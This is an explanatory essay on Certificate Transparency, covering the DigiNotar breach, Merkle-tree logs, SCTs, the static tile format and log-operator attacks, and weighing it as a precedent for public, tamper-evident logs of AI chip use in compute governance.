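# Certificate Transparency as a precedent for public logs of AI chip use

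## What problem did public certificate logs solve, and why compare AI chips?

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper designed it at Google after a 2011 break-in at a Dutch company exposed many people in Iran to eavesdropping. Anyone can read the logs, and changing an old entry leaves a visible trace. According to the project's website, more than 2.5 billion certificates have been logged since 2013. Some people who work on AI governance now cite the system as a model for recording which AI chips exist and what their owners use them for.

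### Certificates and the organisations that issue them

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser encrypts the connection so that nobody along the way can read it. But encryption alone doesn't prove that the site belongs to the bank, so an impostor could set up an encrypted connection with a customer and read everything the customer sends. Certificates are meant to let the browser check who is at the other end, and they depend on two tools from cryptography.

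A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so a hash can stand in for a long document.

To create a digital signature, the owner of a pair of keys keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. The owner's computer calculates the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since.

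A web certificate is a small file stating that a public key belongs to a particular site name. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to vouch for that link, signs the file. On each visit, the site sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the CA's signature against a list of trusted CAs that comes with the browser or the operating system. Browser makers vet the CAs and decide which ones their software will trust.

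That list is the weakness because, according to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, it contains several hundred CAs, and any of them can issue a certificate for any domain name. A browser that receives a certificate for google.com checks whether a CA on the list signed it, not whether Google ever dealt with that CA. A site's owner can therefore choose a careful CA and still be harmed by a careless one in another country. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* describes this as a system with many single points of failure, because an attacker needs only one CA to fail.

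### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that served private customers and the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (2012), the security company Fox-IT's report for the Dutch interior ministry, is the official account of its collapse. An intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network with the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July.

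On 19 July the staff repaired a routine automated test, which immediately found certificates for which the back office had no paperwork. They began revoking the false certificates, which means declaring them invalid before their expiry date. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), lists 128 found on the first day, 129 on the next and 75 more revoked on 27 July. By the end of the month the company believed it had contained the intrusion, and the public knew nothing about it.

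The staff had missed at least one certificate, which covered every address ending in google.com. From 4 August, attackers used it on a massive scale in Iran. They diverted people trying to reach Google to impostor sites, most likely by planting false entries in the servers that translate site names into network addresses, and the certificate made browsers accept those sites as genuine. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. A sample of the rest consisted mainly of proxies and similar services that relay other people's traffic, so nearly all the victims were probably in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, because several users can share one address and some older browsers did not send the request that Fox-IT counted. The attackers could probably read their victims' Gmail messages, and with control of a mailbox they could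 reset the passwords of other accounts.

Browsers at the time checked with the issuing CA whether it had revoked a certificate. DigiNotar's server received 654,313 such requests about the false Google certificate and returned "good" every time, because the certificate was not in its records and "good" was the standard response for an unknown serial number.

A Gmail user in Iran exposed the certificate on 28 August by posting a warning from the Chrome browser on a Google support forum. The certificate had passed the ordinary test, but Chrome rejected it because the browser had an extra built-in check for Google's own sites, called pinning. Most websites had no such protection. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt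 on 20 September.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates made by the intruder and called its list non-exhaustive. The names on them included Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA. Investigators recovered 332 of the certificates from DigiNotar's databases and had one more from the forum post. They knew of the other 198 only from a log file, which recorded the name on each certificate but not the serial number that a CA needs to revoke it. The databases also held 236 serial numbers with no obvious link to any certificate or log entry. Some of those may have come from software errors, but Fox-IT thought it plausible that most or all belonged to further false certificates.

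The logs were unreliable because the logging software ran on the same servers that the intruder controlled. The intruder had deleted records, so the absence of suspicious entries was not evidence that nothing had happened. Fox-IT concluded that the total could not be verified. It also could not rule out that the intruder had made near-copies of legitimate certificates, with the same serial numbers and earlier dates. Every certificate from the affected CAs was therefore suspect, and almost all of them had to be withdrawn. According to Laurie, the loss of the government's certificates stopped the Dutch from buying and selling cars, clearing customs electronically and buying electricity on the international market.

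On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule on its status server so that any certificate missing from the list of known valid ones was treated as revoked. The new rule was sound, but it came seven weeks after the first false certificate and still relied on records that only DigiNotar kept.

### Making misissue visible

*Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 22 November 2011) proposed recording every certificate in a public log outside the CAs' control. CAs would still issue certificates, but browsers would eventually refuse any that were not logged. The aim was to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for a CA to issue a certificate for a domain without the domain owner's knowledge.

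*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the technical standard that followed, states that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissue". A misissued certificate is one that a CA issues in breach of the rules, especially without the consent of whoever controls the name. A log will accept it like any other certificate, but the name's owner can then find it there. The log is structured as a tree of hashes, known as a Merkle tree, so nobody can later remove the certificate unnoticed.

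Educated Guesswork explains why the web settled for detecting abuse instead of preventing it. Someone has to decide who controls a domain name, and outsiders cannot directly verify that decision. Designs that remove human judgment altogether also leave honest owners who lose their keys with no remedy. Whoever has this discretion can abuse it, so the practical approach is to make their decisions public.

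Laurie also considered using pinning, the method that had exposed DigiNotar, for every site. A site that lost its key would then be unreachable until the pin expired, and asking the Chrome team to step in each time would not work for the whole web. Another scheme relied on "notaries", services that scan the internet and report whether they have seen a certificate before. But under this scheme, a site that has just renewed its certificate looks much like a site under attack. CAs already underwent audits, but according to the project's website, these tended to examine operating practices and past performance more than technical correctness.

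In the DigiNotar attack, the false Google certificate was issued on 10 July and the mass interception began on 4 August. If browsers had already rejected unlogged certificates, the intruder would have had to log the certificate publicly before using it, and Google would have had up to 25 days to notice it before the mass interception began. This assumes that Google was monitoring the log and that browsers would have acted on a complaint.

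### What a chip usage log would be for

Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months in data centres. A chip usage log is a tamper-evident record of what identified AI chips did and when, which outsiders can see either in full or as commitments. A commitment is a published hash of a record. The owner can keep the record secret, and anyone who sees it later can use the hash to check that it hasn't been changed. Each entry has to be tied to a particular chip because otherwise nobody could tell which chips have no entries.

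In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya urges the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to publish a hash of its production records each time it adds a batch of chips, and names Certificate Transparency as the precedent. That would establish which chips exist, but a usage log would also have to cover what they do.

The most modest purpose is to back up reports that the law already requires. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. The developer reports the number of operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could produce signed measurements of their own activity, which would give a regulator stronger evidence than the developer's report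 alone.

A log could also help enforce limits on training itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes rules under which some training runs would need approval and others would be illegal. In Shavit's terms, a "prover", the party whose chips are in question, has to satisfy a "verifier", the party that wants evidence about them. The prover may be a company and the verifier its own government.

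The hardest case is an agreement between rival states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine the United States and China each checking that the other obeys a cap on training. They discuss a method called "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, lets the verifier test whether the entries are true, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. As an invented example, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified work accounts for 7 million of them, the verifier only needs to consider what could be done with the remaining 200,000, provided that the data centre really has 10,000 chips and that there is no second site.

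Shavit's design and compute accounting would both give evidence to inspectors, under rules that protect the owner's trade secrets. Neither depends on a log that the public can read, whereas public access is central to the web's certificate logs.

No public log of AI chip use exists today, and there is no working official substitute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has set up an independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies record how many chip-hours each customer uses for billing, but those records are private and each company's cover only its own business. Ansari judges that purpose-built meters in the chips themselves still need years of research and development.

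Current policy focuses on where chips are. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its products. In the US Congress, the proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks by law to stop smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements potentially infeasible, but that one of the bill's sponsors says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Knowing that a chip sits in a licensed data centre would make a usage log easier to build, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

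Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities (CAs) publish the certificates they issue in public logs, domain owners check the logs for certificates they didn't request, and browsers refuse certificates that haven't been logged. Three questions follow from this division of work, and their answers determine whether the web's experience applies to AI chips.

A log of AI chip use is harder to keep complete than a certificate log. A certificate is useful only when a site shows it to a visitor's browser, so an unlogged certificate is useless if the browser requires logging. But a chip's operator can finish a training run in a closed building without showing anything to anyone.

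A public log can expose false entries only if someone checks it. Google has a strong reason to search certificate logs for false certificates in its own name, and it can recognise one immediately. An entry in a chip log doesn't identify anyone who would be harmed if it were false, and the people best able to judge whether it is true work for the company that wrote it.

Certificates and AI chips also differ in what can happen once the record shows a breach. Browser makers could remove DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities with a software update, and the company was bankrupt within a month of the forum post. Chips that their owner already holds will keep running after a verifier stops trusting the log, unless a government, supplier or customer has both the means and the will to act.

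## How does a certificate log work, step by step?

A certificate log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't secretly edit. The operator could delete an entry from the server, as the intruder did with DigiNotar's records, but anyone who had saved one 32-byte hash from the log beforehand could detect the change. The design comes from Laurie's 2013 standard, RFC 6962.

### Reducing a list to one hash

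The log's software hashes each entry separately with SHA-256, a hash function that produces 32-byte hashes. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. These hashes form a Merkle tree, in which the hashes of the entries are the leaves and the hashes above them are the inner nodes. The hash at the top depends on every entry in the list.

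Leaves and inner nodes follow slightly different rules. The sign || means that one string follows directly after another:

- leaf = `SHA-256(0x00 || entry)`
- inner node = `SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)`

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. They stop anyone from passing off an inner node as an entry. Without them, the inner node above the first two entries would be the hash of a 64-byte string made by joining the two leaf hashes. A cheat could present that string as an entry, and its leaf hash would equal the inner node. Doing this with all four pairs in an eight-entry list would produce four false entries with the same top hash as the eight real ones. With the prefixes, the input for a leaf always starts with 0 and the input for an inner node always starts with 1, so the two inputs can never match.

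The tree for eight entries looks like this. H3 is the leaf hash of the third entry, and H3–4 is the inner node above the third and fourth.

```
                      H1–8
                /              \
           H1–4                  H5–8
          /    \                /    \
      H1–2      H3–4        H5–6      H7–8
      /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
     H1  H2    H3  H4      H5  H6    H7  H8
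```

The log's software signs the top hash together with the number of entries and the current time. The result, called a tree head, commits the operator to the exact contents and order of the list at that size.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

Someone who holds a tree head and a copy of one entry can check that the entry is in the log without downloading the rest. The log supplies an inclusion proof, a short list of the hashes that the reader can't calculate alone. For the third entry of eight, the proof has three hashes: H4, H1–2 and H5–8. The reader works upwards from the entry:

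1. H3 = `SHA-256(0x00 || third entry)`
2. H3–4 = `SHA-256(0x01 || H3 || H4)`
3. H1–4 = `SHA-256(0x01 || H1–2 || H3–4)`
4. H1–8 = `SHA-256(0x01 || H1–4 || H5–8)`

If the last result equals the top hash in the signed tree head, the entry is in the log at that position. A false entry could pass this test only if someone found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree below the top, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. The proof's length therefore grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries. Eight entries need 3 hashes, because 2³ is 8. A million entries need about 20, and a billion need about 30. Thirty hashes of 32 bytes each come to 960 bytes.

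In July 2026, one real log held 1,537,260,727 certificates and was gaining about 120 more every second, according to *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'*, a statistics page from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. An inclusion proof for that log needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes. By contrast, Educated Guesswork estimates that a full copy of the valid certificates from just one CA, the non-profit Let's Encrypt, would take about 300 gigabytes.

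### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof applies to a single tree head. Someone who checks the log again later also needs to know that it still contains all its earlier entries in the same order. A consistency proof between the old tree head and the new one shows this.

Suppose the reader saved the tree head when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The old top hash, H1–4, is also an inner node in the new tree, so the log only has to supply H5–8. The reader calculates `SHA-256(0x01 || H1–4 || H5–8)` and compares the result with the new top hash. If the operator had altered or removed one of the first four entries, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and no value the operator supplied for H5–8 would produce a match.

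The proof is longer when the old number of entries is not a power of two. In Laurie's example, a log grows from three entries to seven. The standard splits such uneven trees by giving the left side the largest power of two smaller than the total, then applying the same rule to each side. Three entries split into two and one, so the old top hash came from H1–2 and H3. Seven entries split into four and three. H3 pairs with H4 in the new tree, so the old top hash no longer appears there.

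The log must therefore supply the four hashes H3, H4, H1–2 and H5–7. The reader first combines H1–2 with H3 and checks that the result is the old top hash. The reader then combines H3 with H4 to get H3–4, adds H1–2 on the left to get H1–4, and adds H5–7 on the right to get the new top hash. Because the same H1–2 and H3 go into both top hashes, the first three entries must be the same in both trees.

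The length of a consistency proof depends more on the shape of the trees than on how much the log has grown. A proof that covers growth from six entries to seven needs three hashes, although only one entry is new, while a proof from four to seven needs one. The number of hashes is at most log2 of the new size, rounded up, plus one, which is 31 for a billion entries.

A chip usage log could use the same tree and proofs for measurements from a chip, or for commitments to them, because the leaf rule accepts any string of bytes. But the proofs only show what is on the list and whether the list has changed, so they can't show whether a measurement is true.

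### One certificate from request to browser

First, a site's owner asks a CA for a certificate and proves control of the domain name, often by placing a random value from the CA in the domain's public DNS records.

The finished certificate has to contain a receipt from the log, but the log can't give a receipt for a certificate it hasn't seen. So the CA first creates a precertificate, a signed draft with the same information as the final certificate. The draft also has an extra marker, called a poison extension, that makes browsers reject it. Under the standard, signing the draft commits the CA to issuing the certificate, and misissuing a precertificate counts as misissuing the certificate itself.

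The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the chain of certificates that links it to one of the CA's root certificates, which browsers trust directly. Each log checks the signatures in the chain and rejects the submission if the chain doesn't end in a root on the log's own published list. This check keeps out spam and ties every entry to the CA responsible for it. The log also stores the whole chain, so a CA can't avoid blame by submitting only part of it. The log does not check whether the site's owner asked for the certificate.

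Each log that accepts the precertificate replies with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period. The SCT identifies the log and gives the time of issue in milliseconds. Its signature covers the time and the certificate's contents, so nobody can reuse the SCT for a different certificate.

The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the site's owner, who installs it as usual. A server can also send SCTs separately when a browser connects, but most server software does not support this, according to Chrome's certificate policy. Embedding the SCTs let CAs adopt the system without asking millions of websites to change anything.

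When someone visits the site, the browser removes the SCTs from its copy of the certificate to recover the contents that the logs signed. It then checks each signature against the public keys of the logs that the browser's maker has approved. If the certificate has fewer valid SCTs than the maker's rules require, the browser rejects it. The browser does all of this on the visitor's device, without contacting the logs or looking at the Merkle tree.

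Each log periodically adds a batch of new entries to its tree and signs a new tree head. After signing an SCT, the log must add the certificate within a time limit called the maximum merge delay, which is usually 24 hours. If a log signs an SCT at 10:00 on Monday, for example, the certificate must be in the tree by 10:00 on Tuesday. After that, anyone can ask for an inclusion proof.

A false certificate could therefore be in use for up to a day before it appeared in a properly run log. In the DigiNotar case, this delay would have shortened Google's 25 days of warning by at most one day.

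### Why browsers accept a promise

Requiring the browser to check an inclusion proof would be safer, because a proof doesn't depend on the log's honesty, but it would have delayed certificates. The second part of Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) describes a design in which the CA waits for the tree, then delivers the certificate and proof together. With one tree a day, a site's owner would wait 12 hours on average and 24 at worst. CAs were already issuing certificates in seconds, and an owner who had let a certificate expire would have had a broken site until the next tree was ready.

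The merge delay lets a log sign an SCT immediately, so the CA can issue the certificate without waiting. It also gives the log's operator time to repair a fault before the deadline. The project's website describes this as one purpose of the delay, because browser makers can drop a log that misses the deadline.

An SCT is a weaker guarantee than an inclusion proof. It tells the browser that the log's operator has promised to publish the certificate, but not that the operator has done so, and a dishonest operator could sign an SCT and never add the entry. CAs needed this compromise because a website has to work immediately. A chip usage log might not need it, because an inspector reviewing a month of computing could easily wait a day for the tree to be updated and then ask for inclusion proofs.

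### Who does what

The system divides the work among five roles.

| Role | Main tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CA | Checks who controls the name, submits the precertificate and embeds the SCTs | Let's Encrypt, DigiCert |
| Log operator | Signs SCTs, adds entries to the tree, and publishes entries and tree heads | Google, Sectigo |
| Monitor | Reads every new entry and looks for certificates that should not exist | crt.sh, Cert Spotter |
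| Auditor | Checks that SCTs and tree heads agree with the log | Chrome's compliance monitor |
| Browser | Rejects certificates without enough valid SCTs | Chrome, Safari, Firefox |

One organisation can have several roles. Google makes a browser, runs logs and owns a CA, while Let's Encrypt is a CA that also runs logs.

A monitor first fetches the latest tree head and checks its signature. It then downloads all the entries, builds the tree itself and compares the top hash with the signed one. Whenever a new tree head appears, it downloads the new entries and either rebuilds the tree or checks a consistency proof. It also searches the entries for names that matter to it or its customers. Site owners can subscribe to a monitor, which messages them about each new certificate for their domain.

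An auditor checks a log using only partial information about it. It requests a consistency proof when it has two tree heads from the same log, and an inclusion proof when it has a certificate with an SCT older than the merge delay. If the log can't provide the inclusion proof, the SCT is evidence against the operator, who can't deny having signed it. Laurie leaves open whether the auditor is part of the browser, a separate service or a secondary function of a monitor.

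Google runs one such service for Chrome. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes the program, Monologue, which checks whether logs are reachable, whether they include the certificates they should, and whether their trees are consistent. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling the problems it finds and aim to respond within 24 hours.

Running a log is demanding because mistakes in a Merkle tree are permanent. An operator who has signed a wrong top hash cannot correct it without contradicting that signed statement. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a single bit flipped by a hardware fault or a cosmic ray has been enough to disqualify a log. Chrome also expects every part of a log's public interface to be available at least 99% of the time over any 90 days. In April 2025 only six organisations, including Cloudflare, were running logs.

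### A second version that logs did not adopt

In December 2021, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162; Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) formally replaced the 2013 standard, RFC 6962, but log operators never adopted it.

Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* accepts logs that follow either RFC 6962 or a newer specification called the static CT API, but makes no provision for RFC 9162. A log that Chrome doesn't recognise is of little use to a CA, so an operator would have almost no reason to build one that follows RFC 9162. Engineers still consult the document, though. In *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs*, Westerbaan (2025) recommended it for its fuller explanation to a programmer who had asked for help with consistency proofs.

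### The newer tile-based format

The static CT API addressed two problems that became serious as the web grew. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains them from the experience of Let's Encrypt, which now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013.

One problem was the cost of letting people read the logs. An RFC 6962 log typically keeps its entries in a large database, and readers can request any range of entries or a proof about any certificate. The server has to compute each answer separately and can rarely reuse it for another reader. Let's Encrypt divided its logs into shards, each covering certificates that expire within a particular six-month period, but each shard still took up 7 to 10 terabytes. Its cloud bill for the logs was approaching a million dollars a year. Readers sometimes overloaded the database, and when Let's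 Encrypt limited their requests, the readers fell behind and took longer to spot misissued certificates.

The other problem was the merge delay. A log that signs SCTs faster than it can add entries builds up a backlog, and an outage can push the backlog past the 24-hour limit. Several important logs had exceeded the limit this way. Browser makers can stop trusting a log for this, which leaves CAs with fewer logs to use.

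In the static format, the log publishes its contents as ordinary files called tiles. Each full tile has 256 items, which are either certificate entries or hashes from one level of the tree. A full tile never changes, because the log only grows, so any number of servers can keep copies and pass them on. A full tile of hashes takes up 8 kilobytes and is enough to calculate the next eight levels of the tree. To check one entry among a billion, a reader downloads a handful of these tiles and works out the inclusion proof from them. This takes more data than a ready-made proof of 960 bytes, but the log's server does no calculation.

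CAs submit certificates as before, but the log now assigns the new entry its position in the tree before returning the SCT, which includes that position. Sunlight, the first software for the format, processes a new batch about once a second, so the CA waits a second or two instead of getting an immediate answer. Sunlight also publishes the batch before it replies. The specification allows a log to reply once it has assigned the position and publish slightly later, so Chrome sets a maximum merge delay of one minute for static logs instead of zero.

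This removes most of the original reason for accepting promises. If an entry reaches the tree within seconds, a CA could get an inclusion proof without noticeably delaying the certificate. Browsers still check only the SCT, but Aas sees the position number as a step towards checking the proofs directly.

In *Static Certificate Transparency*, the certificate search service MerkleMap refuses to support the new format and disputes the cost figures. It calculates that storing 20 terabytes in an Amazon database costs about $27,600 a year, and that the whole system should cost no more than $200,000. Aas, however, blames much of the expense on the powerful machines needed to answer readers' requests, which the storage price leaves out. Slow downloads are also a problem, whatever the logs cost. In June 2026 the CA DigiCert postponed closing some of its old logs because a reader could not copy them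 in time (Roos 2026, *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs*).

### How far the logs have moved

Log operators have adopted the change quickly, and CAs more slowly. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced the design in March 2024 in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024). A year later Chrome began to accept SCTs from static logs if the certificate also had at least one from an RFC 6962 log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, explained that the new software had not yet run under the load of a real log and that Chrome wanted a fallback.

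By November 2025 Chrome had approved static logs from three operators. *Discussion: removal of one-6962-log requirement* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed dropping the condition, and Chrome's policy no longer contains it. In November 2025, *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (DeBlasio, 2025) named 13 logs for certificates expiring in 2027, at least four of which used the static format. Let's Encrypt stopped adding certificates to its RFC 6962 logs in December 2025, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists only static logs as operating.

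The new format has not made logs easy to run. In the discussion *Static CT Logs* (Suvorov, 2026), Luke Valenta of Cloudflare reported that Chrome had rejected the company's static logs for the time being because they were intermittently unavailable. Cloudflare planned to submit a new set once it could detect such faults itself.

Most large CAs had barely begun to use static logs in spring 2026. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) counted the SCTs in newly issued certificates and found that Let's Encrypt had switched to preferring static logs on 27 March, while the other large CAs still relied mainly on RFC 6962 logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Google's CA replied that it expected to start submitting to static logs in the second half of the year.

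The delay was partly due to habit. Sectigo used a fixed list of logs and typically changed it only when one of them had problems, according to its engineer Rob Stradling. Apple's rules were also an obstacle. In April 2026 Apple still required at least one SCT from an RFC 6962 log, so a CA that wanted its certificates to work in Safari couldn't give up the old format entirely.

Some operators are combining the two. Yang (2026) announced in *Optimizing RFC 6962 CT Log Data Acquisition Efficiency* that the CA TrustAsia had added tile downloads to two of its existing RFC 6962 logs so that monitors could read them faster, without changing anything else. Chrome has said it will accept new RFC 6962 logs through at least the end of 2026, including logs for certificates that expire in 2028, and has set no date for ending support.

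## Can the log itself lie, and who would notice?

A log operator who helps a dishonest CA can hide a false certificate in two ways. In an omission attack, the operator signs an SCT but never adds the certificate to the tree. In a split view, the operator keeps two versions of the tree, one with the certificate and one without, and shows them to different readers. Merkle trees make both attacks provable, but only to someone who holds the right evidence. Browsers see false certificates before anyone else, but they collect very little of that evidence.

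### How each attack works

Suppose a CA issues a false certificate for google.com, and two log operators sign SCTs for it without publishing it. A visitor's browser finds both signatures valid and accepts the certificate. Google's monitor downloads every entry in both logs and finds nothing wrong. Anyone with a copy of the certificate could expose the operators once the merge delay had passed, because they couldn't supply an inclusion proof for it.

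If browsers did ask for inclusion proofs, a dishonest operator could answer with a split view. The operator builds a second tree that includes the false certificate, signs its top hash, and gives the victim's browser a valid proof for that tree. Monitors keep receiving the first tree. The browser and the monitors can each check that the log has only grown, and the check succeeds because each compares the new top hash only with older ones it has saved.

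The trick fails once somebody holds a tree head from each version. If both tree heads cover eight entries but have different top hashes, the two signatures are enough to prove that the operator cheated. If one covers eight entries and the other twelve, that person can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator can't produce. The operator also can never merge the two trees, so it has to keep showing the victim the false version indefinitely.

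### Why browsers don't ask for proofs

A browser that asks a log for an inclusion proof has to identify the certificate it is checking, which reveals the site the user is visiting. The log's operator also sees the user's internet address. Because only a handful of logs serve the whole web, each operator could build a record of the sites a great many people visit. Treitz and Künnemann (2026) examined the major browsers in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* and found none that checks inclusion proofs with the logs.

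The merge delay is another obstacle, because a new certificate may have no proof yet. The browser could demand proofs for older certificates only, but a CA working with two dishonest log operators could make every false certificate look new. The browser would then discover the fraud only after the connection, if at all.

Educated Guesswork describes ways around the privacy problem. A cryptographic method lets a reader fetch a record without revealing to the server which one, but it is expensive and the blogger knew of no log that offered it. Relaying requests through a proxy also costs money. The Chrome team considered sending them through the DNS servers that already receive the names of the sites a user visits, but seems to have dropped the idea.

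Websites could also deliver the proofs. A site would need a way to fetch its proof a day or so after getting the certificate, and its tree head might then differ from the browser's. A browser with the 5 p.m. tree head can't use a proof for the 4 p.m. one without a consistency proof between them, and asking the log for that brings back the privacy problem.

These difficulties come from web browsing, but an inspector who asks for proofs about a data centre's log tells the owner little that the owner doesn't already know.

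### Gossip

The 2013 standard relied on browsers and other clients to expose split views by exchanging tree heads with each other, which it called gossip. It left the method to a later document. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, drafted that document but abandoned it, and no browser is known to have adopted gossip.

Browsers have no ordinary way to find and contact each other, and many are behind home routers or firewalls that block incoming connections. Apple's iMessage uses gossip for a related system that logs its users' encryption keys, but iMessage apps already exchange messages.

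Monitors can easily compare tree heads among themselves, which catches an operator who shows them different trees. But an operator can still evade this check by showing every monitor the same clean tree and showing the false one only to victims.

### SCTs from separate operators

Browser makers mainly try to make the attack harder to organise. Chrome at first required one SCT from a log run by Google, so users only had to trust Google not to lie. But this forced nearly every CA to use Google's logs, and Chrome later replaced the rule. A certificate now needs SCTs from at least two different operators. Certificates valid for more than 180 days need a third SCT, which can come from one of the same operators.

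A CA that wants to hide a false certificate therefore needs help from two log operators. If only one helps, the certificate appears in the other operator's log. Treitz and Künnemann count seven or eight trusted operators, depending on the browser. The attacker can choose which two to use, so users are safe only if at most one operator is willing to cheat. Adding operators helps the system survive an outage, but it also gives an attacker more pairs to try. Eight operators form 28 possible pairs, and nine form 36.

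This is still much safer than the arrangement that failed with DigiNotar, when a single bad CA among several hundred was enough.

### Chrome's spot checks

Chrome also takes samples, in a system called SCT auditing. Educated Guesswork reproduces a summary by Chrome's Joe DeBlasio, in which the check depends on the user's setting for Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites:

- With Safe Browsing off, Chrome does no auditing.
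- On the default setting, Chrome picks a small share of connections and looks up an SCT from each in Google's records. The lookup is k-anonymous, meaning that the request fits a whole group of SCTs and Google can't tell which one the browser has. If Google should know the SCT and doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the site's name.
- On the enhanced setting, Chrome uploads those three things for every connection it samples.

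Treitz and Künnemann describe auditing as something that users opt into, which fits the enhanced setting better than the default one.

Sampling works best against large attacks. If Chrome audits each connection with probability p, and an attacker uses unlogged certificates on n connections, the chance that at least one gets audited is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were one in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, an attack on 100 connections would have about a 1% chance of discovery. An attack on one connection from each of the 298,140 addresses in the DigiNotar case would almost certainly be caught, if all of them used Chrome with auditing on.

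The formula holds only if the browser's reports reach Google. An attacker who controls a victim's network may be able to block the browser's connection to Google afterwards. The attackers in Iran, who could redirect people trying to reach Google, might have been able to do this. Auditing also doesn't protect the victim during the attack, and everyone else has to trust Google to act on what it learns.

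### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that countersigns a log's tree heads. It saves the last tree head it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two and signs only if the proof is valid. This takes little work, because the witness keeps just one tree head per log and never has to read the entries.

Readers ignore any tree head without enough witness signatures. If they require signatures from three of five witnesses, an operator with two conflicting trees needs three signatures on each, or six in total. At least one witness must then sign both trees, which an honest witness won't do. In general, if readers require k signatures from n witnesses, at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both trees. Requiring two of five would be too weak, because the operator could show one tree to one pair of honest witnesses and the other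 tree to a different pair.

An operator can still publish a properly witnessed top hash and refuse to hand over the entries beneath it. A mirror guards against this by keeping a full copy of the log as well as countersigning the top hash. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (Chopra and Rathi, 2026) uses "cosigner" for both witnesses and mirrors.

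Witnesses do little for today's browsers, which never check tree heads. They would matter more for a log run by a chip owner or a rival state, because there may be no second operator to publish an entry missing from that log.

### Who can be blamed

Treitz and Künnemann worked out which of these arrangements let outsiders prove who was at fault. They modeled the system's rules in Tamarin, a program that either finds an attack on a protocol or proves that none exists. The attacker in their model controls the network but can't break the cryptography, and CAs, log operators and monitors can all be dishonest.

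The analysis tested for accountability, which means that when a browser accepts a certificate whose contents no CA properly verified, the evidence must identify all the responsible parties and no one else. The monitor needs a description of what a correct certificate would contain, which in the model comes from the domain's owner.

| System | Who must be honest for outsiders to blame the right CA? | Can an honest monitor prove that a log cheated? |
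|---|---|---|
| Plain Certificate Transparency | Monitor and logs | No |
| With gossip | Monitor and logs | Yes |
| With SCT auditing | Monitor | Yes, for audited certificates |

Plain Certificate Transparency fails if a log operator is dishonest. The operator can hide the entry for a wrongly issued certificate, which leaves the monitor with nothing to report and nobody to blame. If the logs are honest, the evidence always leads to the certificate authority responsible.

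SCT auditing removes the need for honest logs because the browser submits the certificate itself. The certificate carries the CA's signature, which proves who issued it, and the SCTs prove which log operators promised to publish it. The guarantee covers only the certificates that browsers audit, and it fails if the monitor receives a false certificate and ignores it. Treitz and Künnemann show that signed receipts from the monitor would expose that failure too, although nobody has developed the idea into a full proposal.

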